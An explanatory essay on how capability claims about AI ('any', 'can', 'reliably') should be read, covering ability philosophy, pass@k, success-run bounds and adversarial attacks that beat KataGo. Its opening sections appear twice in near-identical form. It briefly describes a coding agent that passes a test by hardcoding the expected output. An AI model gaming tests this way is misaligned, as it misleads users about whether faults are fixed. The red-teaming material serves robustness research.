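# "Any", "arbitrary" and "reliably" in claims about AI capability: typical and worst-case competence

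## What "can", "any" and "reliably" commit a speaker to

People mostly describe what an artificial intelligence system can do in ordinary words, saying that it can write any program or that it answers medical questions reliably. The speaker may mean that the system usually succeeds, that it succeeds throughout some range of cases, or that it never fails. Good evidence for one of these claims can be close to worthless for another. The ambiguity seldom matters in conversation, but it matters a good deal once somebody has to act on the description.

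Typical competence is the success rate on cases drawn from some distribution, meaning a pattern of which cases turn up and how often. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored test tasks, estimates that rate. A worst-case guarantee is a bound on failure that holds for every case under discussion, including one that an opponent has picked because it looks likely to go wrong. A system may succeed on 99% of the cases people usually bring to it and still fail every time on one that a determined outsider could find in an afternoon.

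The sentence "This agent can fix any bug" has at least four readings. A bug is a fault in a computer program, and an agent here is an AI model that works through a task on its own by reading files, running commands and editing code. A salesman and an engineer in a safety review might both say the sentence, but they would owe their listeners different things.

| What the speaker may mean | What proves it | What refutes it | What leaves it open |
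|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has fixed at least one bug | One fix that works | A check of its whole record that turns up no working fix | Failures on other bugs, however many |
| It fixes most bugs of a stated kind | A large random sample of that kind, with a success rate clearly above half | The same sample with a rate clearly below half | A few hand-picked successes, or a few hand-picked failures |
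| It fixes each bug with probability at least p | Repeated attempts on every bug, or an argument that covers them all | One bug on which repeated attempts succeed clearly less often than p | A high average over many bugs, each tried once |
| It fixes every bug | A check of every bug, or a proof | One bug that it fails to fix | Any number of successes short of all |

For the two middle rows, "proves" has to mean "supports at a stated level of confidence", because a random sample can always mislead. Even so, the table rules out some common inferences. Enthusiasts tend to infer too much from a recorded demonstration, which shows only that the agent has fixed a bug. Sceptics tend to infer too much from a customer's screenshot of one botched repair, which refutes the claim that the agent fixes every bug but is almost no evidence against the claim that it fixes most of them.

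### Every bug, or whichever one you pick

Logicians sort claims like these by their quantifier, the word that determines how much of a class a statement covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* treats "some" as overlap between two sets and "all" as the inclusion of one set in another. For a bug-fixing agent, the two sets are the bugs and the things the agent fixes. "It fixes some bug" is an existential claim, ∃x (Bug(x) ∧ Fixes(x)). It is true if the sets share a member, so one example proves it. "It fixes all bugs" is a universal claim, ∀x (Bug(x) → Fixes(x)). It is true only if the first set lies entirely inside the second, so a single bug the agent doesn't fix refutes it.

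Denying a universal claim means making an existential one, and vice versa. Someone who denies that an agent fixes every bug is saying that it fails on at least one, which a single example can prove. Denying that it fixes even one bug is a universal claim that it fails on all of them, which a single success would refute. An unqualified "AI can't do this" therefore carries the same burden of proof as the claim that AI always succeeds.

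"Any" is harder to define than "some" or "all" because it can behave like either. It is close to "some" in "Did you take any?" and close to "all" in "I can beat any of you". *Any and its 'free choice'* (Van der Auwera, 2024) surveys the long argument among linguists over the word. Most of the linguists it covers think "any" has a single meaning, and the most popular proposal goes back to the philosopher Zeno Vendler, who in 1962 described that meaning as freedom of choice. In his example, repeated in *On Vendler's Freedom of Choice* (Polakof, 2021), someone holds out a basket of apples and says "Take any one of them", leaving the choice to the hearer. Bertrand Russell had a similar idea in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), where "any" member of a class means one or another of them and "it is irrelevant which we take".

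Vendler calls this a "blank warranty", a phrase which the blog post *Each, Every, and All* (2012) quotes. The speaker signs it and the hearer fills in the names. Someone who says that any doctor will tell you something is committed to that claim about Dr. Jones, and about twenty-five other doctors if you choose to consult them. On this account, the sentence about the agent is a forecast that covers bugs nobody has met yet. Such a forecast doesn't require a track record. Polakof notes that people accept that any perpetual-motion engine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, although no such engine exists.

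"Whichever bug you pick, the agent will fix it" often means the same as "the agent fixes every bug", but the two claims can differ in two ways. One difference is between doing things singly and doing them together. Bledin's slides on free choice analyse "I can catch any raven" as "for each raven, I can catch it", which doesn't imply that I can catch them all. An agent that has an independent 99% chance of fixing each of 200 bugs will fix all of them only about 13% of the time, since 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

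The other concerns who picks. Vendler imagined a bag of a hundred marbles from which someone inspects ten at random and finds all ten red. He observed that any one marble we care to pick is then quite likely to be red, but it is much less likely that every one is red. If every count of red marbles from 0 to 100 was equally likely at the start, the next marble drawn at random is red with probability 11/12, about 92%, while all hundred are red with probability 11/101, about 11%. The 92% holds only if the marble is picked at random. If the person picking can see into the bag and has bet on finding a marble that isn't red, "any one you pick will be red" is exactly as strong a claim as "every one is red".

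Unlike "any marble in the bag", "any bug" does not specify its domain, the range of cases that "any" covers. Speakers usually leave the listener to guess it. Someone who looks into a fridge and says that everything has gone off means everything in that fridge. A developer who claims to be able to fix "any bug" may mean any bug in this codebase, any bug that a user can reproduce, or any bug small enough to fix without redesigning the product. The claim needs some restriction, because without one it is false of everyone. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, so if a customer's program is supposed to do this, it has a fault that nobody can repair.

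When a speaker leaves the restriction on "any bug" unstated, the agent's defenders and critics can each change it to suit their side. Defenders can respond to a failure by saying they never meant that sort of bug, and critics can respond to a success by widening the domain to include bugs that no human engineer would fix either. A reasonable test of a restriction is whether a listener could have stated it before seeing the result.

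Many capability claims have no explicit quantifier. "The agent fixes bugs" is a generic, like "tigers are striped", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows that such sentences convey little about numbers. "Ravens are black" doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, and they reject "humans are right-handed" although more than nine in ten are. Nor can a generic be read as containing an unspoken "usually", because books usually are paperbacks, yet "books are paperbacks" sounds false. A generic claim allows exceptions but doesn't specify how many. One failed repair therefore can't refute "the agent fixes bugs", and a benchmark score of 40% doesn't clearly refute it either. Speakers can make the claim comfortably, but it is a poor basis for relying on the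 agent.

### Why "can" is hard

The sentence would still be unclear if "any bug" were replaced with one named bug, because "can" is unclear too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two cases that the philosopher Anthony Kenny used in 1975 to argue that a person may lack the ability to do something even though it is possible for them to do it. In the first, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. The hit was possible, since it happened, but the player doesn't have the ability to hit the bullseye. In the second, a person can pick out a card from a pack on request that is either red or black, but can't pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, an agent that alters a line of code at random can always deliver a patch that is either right or wrong, but nobody would count it as able to deliver a right one.

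One fluke is not enough to establish "can", but it is enough to refute "cannot". Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* describes a child who is bad at darts and says that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her claim seems untrue, but her mother's reply that she can't also seems wrong, because the child might get lucky. Similarly, the holder of a ticket in a fair lottery is neither "able to win" nor "unable to win". Since neither word fits such cases, anyone who argues that a system is safe because it cannot do some harmful thing has to rule out even lucky successes.

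Santorio explains the pattern causally. On his account, saying that someone is able to do something presupposes that some state of theirs is enough, in favourable circumstances, to bring it about. An expert's intention to throw is enough for a hit as long as there is no gust of wind and nobody jogs her elbow, whereas a beginner's leaves the rest to chance. The subject needs no will or purpose, and Santorio applies the account to steel that is able to withstand a load, so it also extends to software. *Abilities and Success* rejects the view that success shows ability because of cases like Kenny's, but traces the view's appeal to two plausible principles, that a past success entails a past ability and that "cannot" entails "will not". The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes a simple ability, which anyone who rolled a six with a fair die had, from an intentional ability, which requires some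 control over the result and is the kind that buyers of software want.

On an older approach, the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces it through G. E. Moore, who in 1912 wrote "choose" where later philosophers wrote "try". The analysis is useful for AI because it distinguishes a model that fails at a task from one that declines it. One of its well-known counterexamples is Keith Lehrer's case of a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. The conditional is true of him, since he would succeed if he tried to take one, but he is incapable of trying, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

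The reverse also happens, as when a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. She had the ability to hole it, but it is false that she would have holed it if she tried, because she did try. The usual defence distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability until she has a racket, a ball and somewhere to stand. Perhaps the golfer kept the general ability but lacked the specific one at that moment. That may save the analysis for specific abilities, but a claim such as "this agent can fix any bug" concerns a general one. Kittle also objects that people say "can" and "is able to" of things that don't try to do anything, such as asteroids and particle detectors.

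A more recent proposal by the philosopher Romy Jaster replaces the all-or-nothing "would" with a proportion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, someone has an ability if they succeed in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant situations in which they intend to. The golfer can therefore miss once and still have the ability. But anyone using this definition has to specify what proportion is high enough and which situations are relevant.

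### Harding and Sharadin on what a model can do

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), adapt the conditional analysis to language models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried" (their quotation marks). They say any such account should require reliability, since a program that outputs words uniformly at random will sometimes print a correct answer without being capable of the task. It should also distinguish competence from performance, because a model may fail under one wording of a question and succeed under another. Finally, it should not credit a model with a capability when its success is a coincidence.

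Their definition is roughly that a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across a range of test queries, the model's output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how the model picks its words. Elicitation is evaluators' term for finding good conditions, along with suitable tools, extra training and enough computing effort. The definition thus makes an existential claim (some conditions exist) that contains something close to a universal one (reliably, across queries).

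The word "tried" is philosophically awkward, but a tester can judge from behaviour whether a model tried a task. An output counts as an attempt if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user asked for 24 + 34 instead, a model that was adding would answer 58, but this one would still answer 57. A less artificial example is a coding agent that makes a failing test pass by writing code that recognises the test's particular input and returns the expected result. The code fails when the input changes, so passing the test was not evidence that the agent could repair the fault.

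Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards the outputs that fail this test and measures success on the rest. That is sensible for a researcher who wants to know what a model is able to do, but it can make a product look better than it is. If an agent given 100 bugs does something else on 20 of them and repairs 72 of the other 80, the procedure scores it at 90%, though its user has only 72 of the 100 bugs repaired. Harding and Sharadin warn against ability claims where the model "tries" on only a narrow range of queries. They also allow for a narrower, deployment-specific ability that holds fixed whatever the user can't change, which is usually the one a customer should ask about. They concede that the test is imprecise, because for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, and because outward behaviour can never fully establish what a model was doing.

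### How often, and on which cases

None of these accounts puts a number on "reliably", and I doubt that one number could serve.

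## What "can", "any" and "reliably" commit a speaker to

People mostly describe what an AI system can do in ordinary words, such as "it can write any program" or "it answers medical questions reliably." The speaker may mean that the system usually succeeds, that it succeeds throughout some range of cases, or that it never fails. This ambiguity seldom matters in conversation, but it becomes important when somebody has to act on the description. Good evidence for one of these claims can be almost useless as evidence for another.

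Typical competence is a system's success rate on cases drawn from some distribution, meaning a pattern of which cases turn up and how often. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored test tasks, estimates that rate. A worst-case guarantee is a bound on failure that holds for every case under discussion, including one that an opponent has picked because the system seems likely to fail on it. A system may succeed on 99% of the cases people usually bring to it and still fail every time on one that a determined opponent could find in an afternoon.

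The sentence "This agent can fix any bug" has at least four readings. A bug is a fault in a computer program, and an agent here is an AI model that works through a task on its own by reading files, running commands and editing code. A salesman might say the sentence, and so might an engineer in a safety review, but they would have different obligations to their listeners.

| What the speaker may mean | What proves it | What refutes it | What leaves it open |
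|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has fixed at least one bug | One fix that works | A check of its whole record that turns up no working fix | Failures on other bugs, however many |
| It fixes most bugs of a stated kind | A large random sample of that kind, with a success rate clearly above half | The same sample with a rate clearly below half | A few hand-picked successes, or a few hand-picked failures |
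| It fixes each bug with probability at least p | Repeated attempts on every bug, or an argument that covers them all | One bug on which repeated attempts succeed clearly less often than p | A high average over many bugs, each tried once |
| It fixes every bug | A check of every bug, or a proof | One bug that it fails to fix | Any number of successes short of all |

For the two middle rows, "proves" has to mean "supports at a stated level of confidence", because a random sample can always mislead. The table still rules out some common inferences. Enthusiasts tend to overuse recorded demonstrations, each of which shows only that the agent has fixed a bug. Sceptics tend to overuse customers' screenshots. A screenshot of one botched repair refutes the claim that the agent fixes every bug but barely weakens the claim that it fixes most of them.

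### Every bug, or whichever one you pick

Logicians classify claims like these by their quantifier, the word that specifies how much of a class a claim covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* treats "some" as overlap between two sets and "all" as the inclusion of one set in another. Here, the two sets are the bugs and the things the agent fixes. "It fixes some bug" is an existential claim, ∃x (Bug(x) ∧ Fixes(x)). It is true if the sets share a member, so one fixed bug proves it. "It fixes all bugs" is a universal claim, ∀x (Bug(x) → Fixes(x)). It is true only if every bug is among the things the agent fixes, so one bug the agent doesn't fix refutes it.

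Denying a universal claim produces an existential one, and vice versa. Denying that the agent fixes every bug means claiming that it fails on at least one, which a single example can prove, while denying that it fixes even one bug means claiming that it fails on all of them. An unqualified "AI can't do this" therefore needs as much proof as the claim that AI can always do it, and a single success refutes it.

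"Any" is harder to define than "some" or "all" because it can behave like either. It is close to "some" in "Did you take any?" and close to "all" in "I can beat any of you". Linguists have long argued over the word, but most of those surveyed in Van der Auwera's *Any and its 'free choice'* (2024) think it has a single meaning. The most popular account of that meaning comes from the philosopher Zeno Vendler, who described it in 1962 as freedom of choice. Polakof (2021), in *On Vendler's Freedom of Choice*, repeats his example of someone who holds out a basket of apples and says "Take any one of them", which leaves the choice to the hearer. Bertrand Russell came close to the same idea in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), where "any" member of a class means one or another of them and "it is irrelevant which we take".

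Vendler's image for this, quoted in the blog post *Each, Every, and All* (2012), is a "blank warranty" that the speaker signs and the hearer fills in with names. Someone who says that any doctor will tell you a certain thing is committed to Dr. Jones saying it, and to twenty-five other doctors saying it if you consult them. On this account, the sentence about the agent is a forecast that covers bugs nobody has met yet. It doesn't even require a track record. In another of Vendler's examples, people accept that any perpetual-motion engine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, although no such engine exists.

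"Whichever bug you pick, the agent will fix it" often means the same as "the agent fixes every bug", but the two can differ if the first is about fixing any single bug and the second is about fixing all of them together. In slides on free choice, Bledin paraphrases "I can catch any raven" as "for each raven, I can catch it", which doesn't imply that I can catch them all. If an agent has a 99% chance of fixing each of 200 bugs, independently of the others, it fixes all 200 only about 13% of the time, since 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

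The strength of a claim with "any" also depends on who does the picking. Vendler imagined a bag of a hundred marbles from which someone inspects ten at random and finds all ten red. He observed that the probability that any one marble is red is now quite high, but the probability that every one is red is much lower. If every count of red marbles from 0 to 100 was equally likely at the start, the next marble drawn at random is red with probability 11/12, about 92%, while all hundred are red with probability 11/101, about 11%. The 92% applies only if the marble is picked at random. If the picker can see into the bag and has bet against red, "any one you pick will be red" is as strong a claim as "every one is red".

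Speakers who say "any bug" usually leave the listener to guess the domain, the range of cases that a word such as "any" covers. Someone who looks into a fridge and says that everything has gone off means everything in that fridge. Similarly, a developer who says "any bug" may mean any bug in this codebase, or any bug that a user can reproduce. A claim to be able to fix any bug needs some restriction, because without one it is false of everyone. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, so nobody can fix a customer's program that is supposed to do this.

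Unstated restrictions make it easy for both sides to cheat. When the agent fails, its defenders can claim they never meant that sort of bug. When it succeeds, its critics can widen the domain to include bugs that no human engineer would fix either. A reasonable test of a restriction is whether a listener could have stated it before seeing the result.

Many capability claims have no quantifier. "The agent fixes bugs" is a generic, like "tigers are striped", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows that such sentences give little information about numbers. For example, "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, and they reject "humans are right-handed" although more than nine in ten are. Reading generics as if they contained an unspoken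 "usually" doesn't solve the problem, because "books are paperbacks" sounds false even though books usually are paperbacks. A generic claim allows exceptions without specifying how many. One failed repair can't refute "the agent fixes bugs", and a benchmark score of 40% doesn't clearly refute it either, so the claim is a poor one to rely on.

### Why "can" is hard

Even if a claim names one bug instead of saying "any bug", the word "can" still leaves it unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the philosopher Anthony Kenny's 1975 objections to the theory that a person can do something if it is possible for them to do it. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime, which shows that the hit was possible, but the player still doesn't have the ability to hit the bullseye. In Kenny's other example, anyone can pick out from a pack, on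 request, a card that is either red or black, but that doesn't make them able to pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, an agent that alters a line of code at random can always deliver a patch that is either right or wrong, but nobody would count that as being able to deliver a right one.

A single lucky success does not establish "can", but it is enough to refute "cannot". Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, describes a child who is bad at darts and says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her claim seems untrue, but her mother's reply that she can't also seems wrong, because the child might get lucky. Similarly, someone holding a ticket in a fair lottery is neither "able to win" nor "unable to win". Anyone who argues that a system is safe because it cannot do some harmful thing therefore has to rule out even lucky successes.

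Santorio gives a causal explanation of the pattern, on which saying that someone is able to do something presupposes that some state of theirs is enough, in favourable circumstances, to bring it about. An expert's intention to throw is enough for a hit as long as there is no gust of wind and nobody pushes her, whereas a beginner with the same intention also needs luck. The account doesn't require the subject to have a will or purpose, and Santorio applies it to steel that is able to withstand a load, so it extends easily to software.

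*Abilities and Success* uses cases from Kenny to reject the view that success shows ability, but traces the view's appeal to two plausible principles, that a past success entails a past ability and that "cannot" seems to entail "will not". The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but intentional ability requires some control over the result, which is what buyers of software want.

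An older approach, the conditional analysis, says that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces it through G. E. Moore, who in 1912 wrote "choose" where later philosophers wrote "try". The analysis is useful for AI because it separates a model that fails at a task from a model that declines it, but it has well-known counterexamples. Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets. The conditional is true of him, because he would succeed if he tried to take one from the bowl, but he is incapable of trying, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

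Someone can also have an ability and fail when she tries, as when a good golfer misses an easy putt. She had the ability to hole it, but it is false that she would have holed it if she tried, because she did try. Defenders of the analysis usually distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability until she has a racket, a ball and somewhere to stand. Perhaps the golfer kept the general ability but lacked the specific one at that moment. That may save the analysis for specific abilities, but "this agent can fix any bug" ascribes a general one. Kittle also objects that people say "can" and "is able to" of things that don't try to do anything, such as asteroids and particle detectors.

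A more recent proposal, by the philosopher Romy Jaster, gives up the all-or-nothing "would". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, someone has the ability to do something if they succeed in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant situations in which they intend to do it. The golfer can still have the ability despite the miss, because it is only one situation among many. But whether someone has an ability now depends on what proportion is high enough and which situations are relevant, and someone has to specify both.

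### A definition for language models

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), adapt the conditional analysis to machines. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried" (their quotation marks). They want the account to require reliability, because a program that outputs words uniformly at random will occasionally print a correct answer, but that doesn't make it capable of much. They want it to separate competence from performance, because a model may fail under one wording of a question and succeed under another. They also want it to avoid crediting a model with a capability when it succeeds by coincidence.

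Their definition is roughly that a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across a range of test queries when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings that control word selection. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for finding good conditions, along with suitable tools, extra training and enough computing effort. The definition thus makes an existential claim (some conditions exist) that contains something closer to a universal one (reliably, across queries).

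The word "tried" is awkward, but it can be tested through behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's answer of 57 is correct. But if the 23 were changed to 24, a model that was adding would change its answer, while this one would still answer 57. A less artificial example is a coding agent that makes a failing test pass by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected result. The code fails when the input changes, so passing the original test isn't evidence that the agent could repair the fault.

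Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards the outputs that fail this test and measures success on the rest. That is sensible for a researcher who wants to know what a model is able to do, but it can make a product look better than it is. Suppose an agent is given 100 bugs, does something else on 20 of them, and repairs 72 of the remaining 80. The procedure scores it at 90%, although the user has only 72 of the 100 bugs repaired. Harding and Sharadin warn against ability claims where the model "tries" on only a narrow range of queries. They also allow for a deployment-specific ability, which holds fixed whatever the user can't change and is usually the one a customer should ask about. They concede that the test is imprecise, because any change to the input may matter for some tasks, such as translation, and outward behaviour can never fully settle what a model was doing.

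### How often, and on which cases

None of these accounts gives a success rate for "reliably", and no single rate would suit every capability. A baseball player who gets a hit in three of every ten at-bats is very good at hitting, but a surgeon who succeeded in only three of every ten routine operations would be incompetent. Harding and Sharadin note in a footnote that the threshold for machines also depends on the capability, since people may worry about a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, if the model does it in even one situation. For an agent that fixes bugs, the required rate should depend on how much harm a bad fix would do and who would catch it. A 70 per cent success rate is useful if an engineer reads every patch, but dangerously low if the patches go straight into a hospital's systems.

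A success rate also depends on the mix of cases it is measured over. If the agent fixes 95% of easy bugs and 40% of hard ones, it scores 89.5% on a test with nine easy bugs for every hard one, and 45.5% on a test with nine hard bugs for every easy one. The agent is the same in both tests, so either figure means little unless the mix is reported with it.

Repeated attempts need their own notation. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

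pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

For the same agent on the same bug, with p = 0.5 and k = 10, pass@10 is about 99.9% and pass^10 is about 0.1%. Pass@10 is the right figure for someone who can run ten attempts and has an easy, trustworthy way to find one that works. Pass^10 suits a business whose agent handles the same request all day with nobody checking the results.

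The two measures can also distinguish agents that have the same average score. Suppose one agent always fixes nine bugs in ten and never fixes the tenth, while a second agent fixes every bug with probability 0.9. A benchmark that tries each bug once gives both about 90%. With five attempts per bug, the first agent still averages 90% on both pass@5 and pass^5, while the second gets 99.999% and 59%. The claim "it fixes each bug with probability at least 0.9" is true only of the second agent. Applying the formulas to the overall average, as if every bug had the same p, would wrongly give the first agent 99.999% and 59% as well.

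### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent has fixed n randomly chosen bugs in a row without a failure. What success rate does that establish? If the true rate were only R, the chance of n straight successes would be R^n. When that number is small, the clean run counts strongly against any rate as low as R, and the confidence that the run provides is

C = 1 − R^n.

Engineers call this the success-run formula. At 95% confidence, R^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln R = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For a small failure rate f = 1 − R, ln R ≈ −f, so f ≈ 3/n. A run of 300 trials without failure bounds the failure rate at about 1%, and a run of 30,000 at about 0.01%. The same arithmetic limits what test driving can show about rare crashes, with miles in place of trials.

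The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or higher would get through 300 trials without a failure at most about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 1%, which would depend on what one believed beforehand. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the cases the system will handle in use, and that the system stays the same. Strictly, a developer who ships a new version of the model has to start counting again from zero. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the 95% bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

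After n random trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate is about 3/n, which never reaches zero. An agent that fails on one bug in 50,000 has about a 55% chance of passing all 30,000 trials in a random sample. Even with a thousand times as many trials, a sufficiently rare failure would probably go undetected. A finite random sample therefore can't prove a universal claim over an unlimited domain. It can only lower the bound on how often exceptions turn up by chance, and that bound doesn't apply when an opponent searches for them.

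Computer scientists have long made this distinction when analysing algorithms. Average-case analysis measures how an algorithm performs over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and worst-case analysis measures how it performs on the input it handles worst. The simplest form of quicksort, a sorting method, takes the first item of a list, divides the rest into items smaller and larger than it, and repeats the process on each group. On 1,000 distinct items in random order, it makes about 11,000 comparisons on average. If the list is already in order, it makes 499,500. A test on random lists would practically never include that case, yet people often give sorting programs lists that are already sorted, and anyone who knows the method can do so deliberately.

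When a domain is small enough, checking every case avoids the limits of sampling. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit positive integers, so 8,100 checks are enough to show that a calculator adds any two of them correctly. The same claim about a language model is harder to check, because its answers may vary from run to run and a user can phrase each sum in endless ways. When the domain is too big to check, a proof can cover it, as a proof about a sorting program covers every list. But a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as success. Such a statement exists for "sorted" but not for "fixed" as applied to bugs in general, although a particular program may have a specification precise enough to prove things about.

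The remaining method is a deliberate search for failures, in which people or programs hunt for the inputs most likely to break the system. This is the easiest way to refute a universal claim, since one failure is enough. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. The formula C = 1 − R^n does not apply, because nobody drew the cases at random, and the strength of the evidence depends on the searchers' skill, time and access to the system.

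## Go programs: stronger than any human, yet beaten by weak opponents

The deliberate search for failures in programs that play the board game Go is unusually well documented. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five. Lee later described Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated" (quoted in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, 2023). KataGo, a free program first developed by the computer scientist David Wu, is stronger still. In 2022 an opponent that loses to novices began beating KataGo almost every time.

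### What "superhuman" rests on

The usual evidence that a Go program is superhuman is its Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated KataGo's rating through a chain of comparisons. An older program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed that it would therefore beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which put it at 4,245 or more when the top human stood at 3,845. From there they worked across to KataGo using games between programs, and arrived at about 4,500 for KataGo with a modest amount of search. The 20 games are the only human ones in the chain. As they acknowledge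 in a footnote, 20 straight wins support a win rate of only about 83% at 95% confidence. (The success-run formula gives 86%, because it puts all of the 5% on one side.)

The rating probably still describes ordinary play accurately. In 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat KataGo two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap, which Lantz describes in *Go Lives* as roughly one extra move.

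All this evidence comes from opponents who were trying to play good Go. Elo ratings also represent strength as a single number, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C.

### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a new network, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. They could run any position through KataGo's network but could not read or change its internals. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the adversary first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

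The first successful adversary exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 99.9% of the time. Some Go players dismissed this as a quirk of one ruleset, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the forum MetaFilter. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under those rules and that they had configured it to play by them. They also barred it from passing early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the adversarial training against the patched program.

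The second adversary did not need the passing trick and beat KataGo with or without the patch. Search is measured in visits, the steps the program takes to explore possible continuations before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched KataGo) | 1,048 | 100% |
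| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and about a million games, compared with nearly 57 million for KataGo.

The adversary was nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice among the researchers beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It had learned to exploit one kind of mistake, and it gave up most of the board while setting that mistake up, so an opponent who doesn't make the mistake wins comfortably. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but no single rating can fit both that result and its losses to beginners.

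### The encircled group

A player captures a group of connected stones in Go by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. The KataGo network's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

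Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information around the ring but cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and reproduced the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, enough to make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* quotes Pelrine as saying that intermediate amateurs can learn the method.

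### Defences, and new attackers

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 400 games against the new version with search. After Wang and colleagues retrained it against that version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which had by then run for much longer and covered more positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary against the current program and then training the program against that adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Their transformer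 program won two of three games against professionals.

The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each program. The last column gives each adversary's training compute, including any it inherited from an earlier adversary, as a share of the program's.

| Defended program | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
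| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained, first | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained, second | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer program | Ring attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

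The 467% mostly reflects how little training the transformer program had received, rather than a successful defence. Adapting the existing adversary to the program took less compute than training the program itself.

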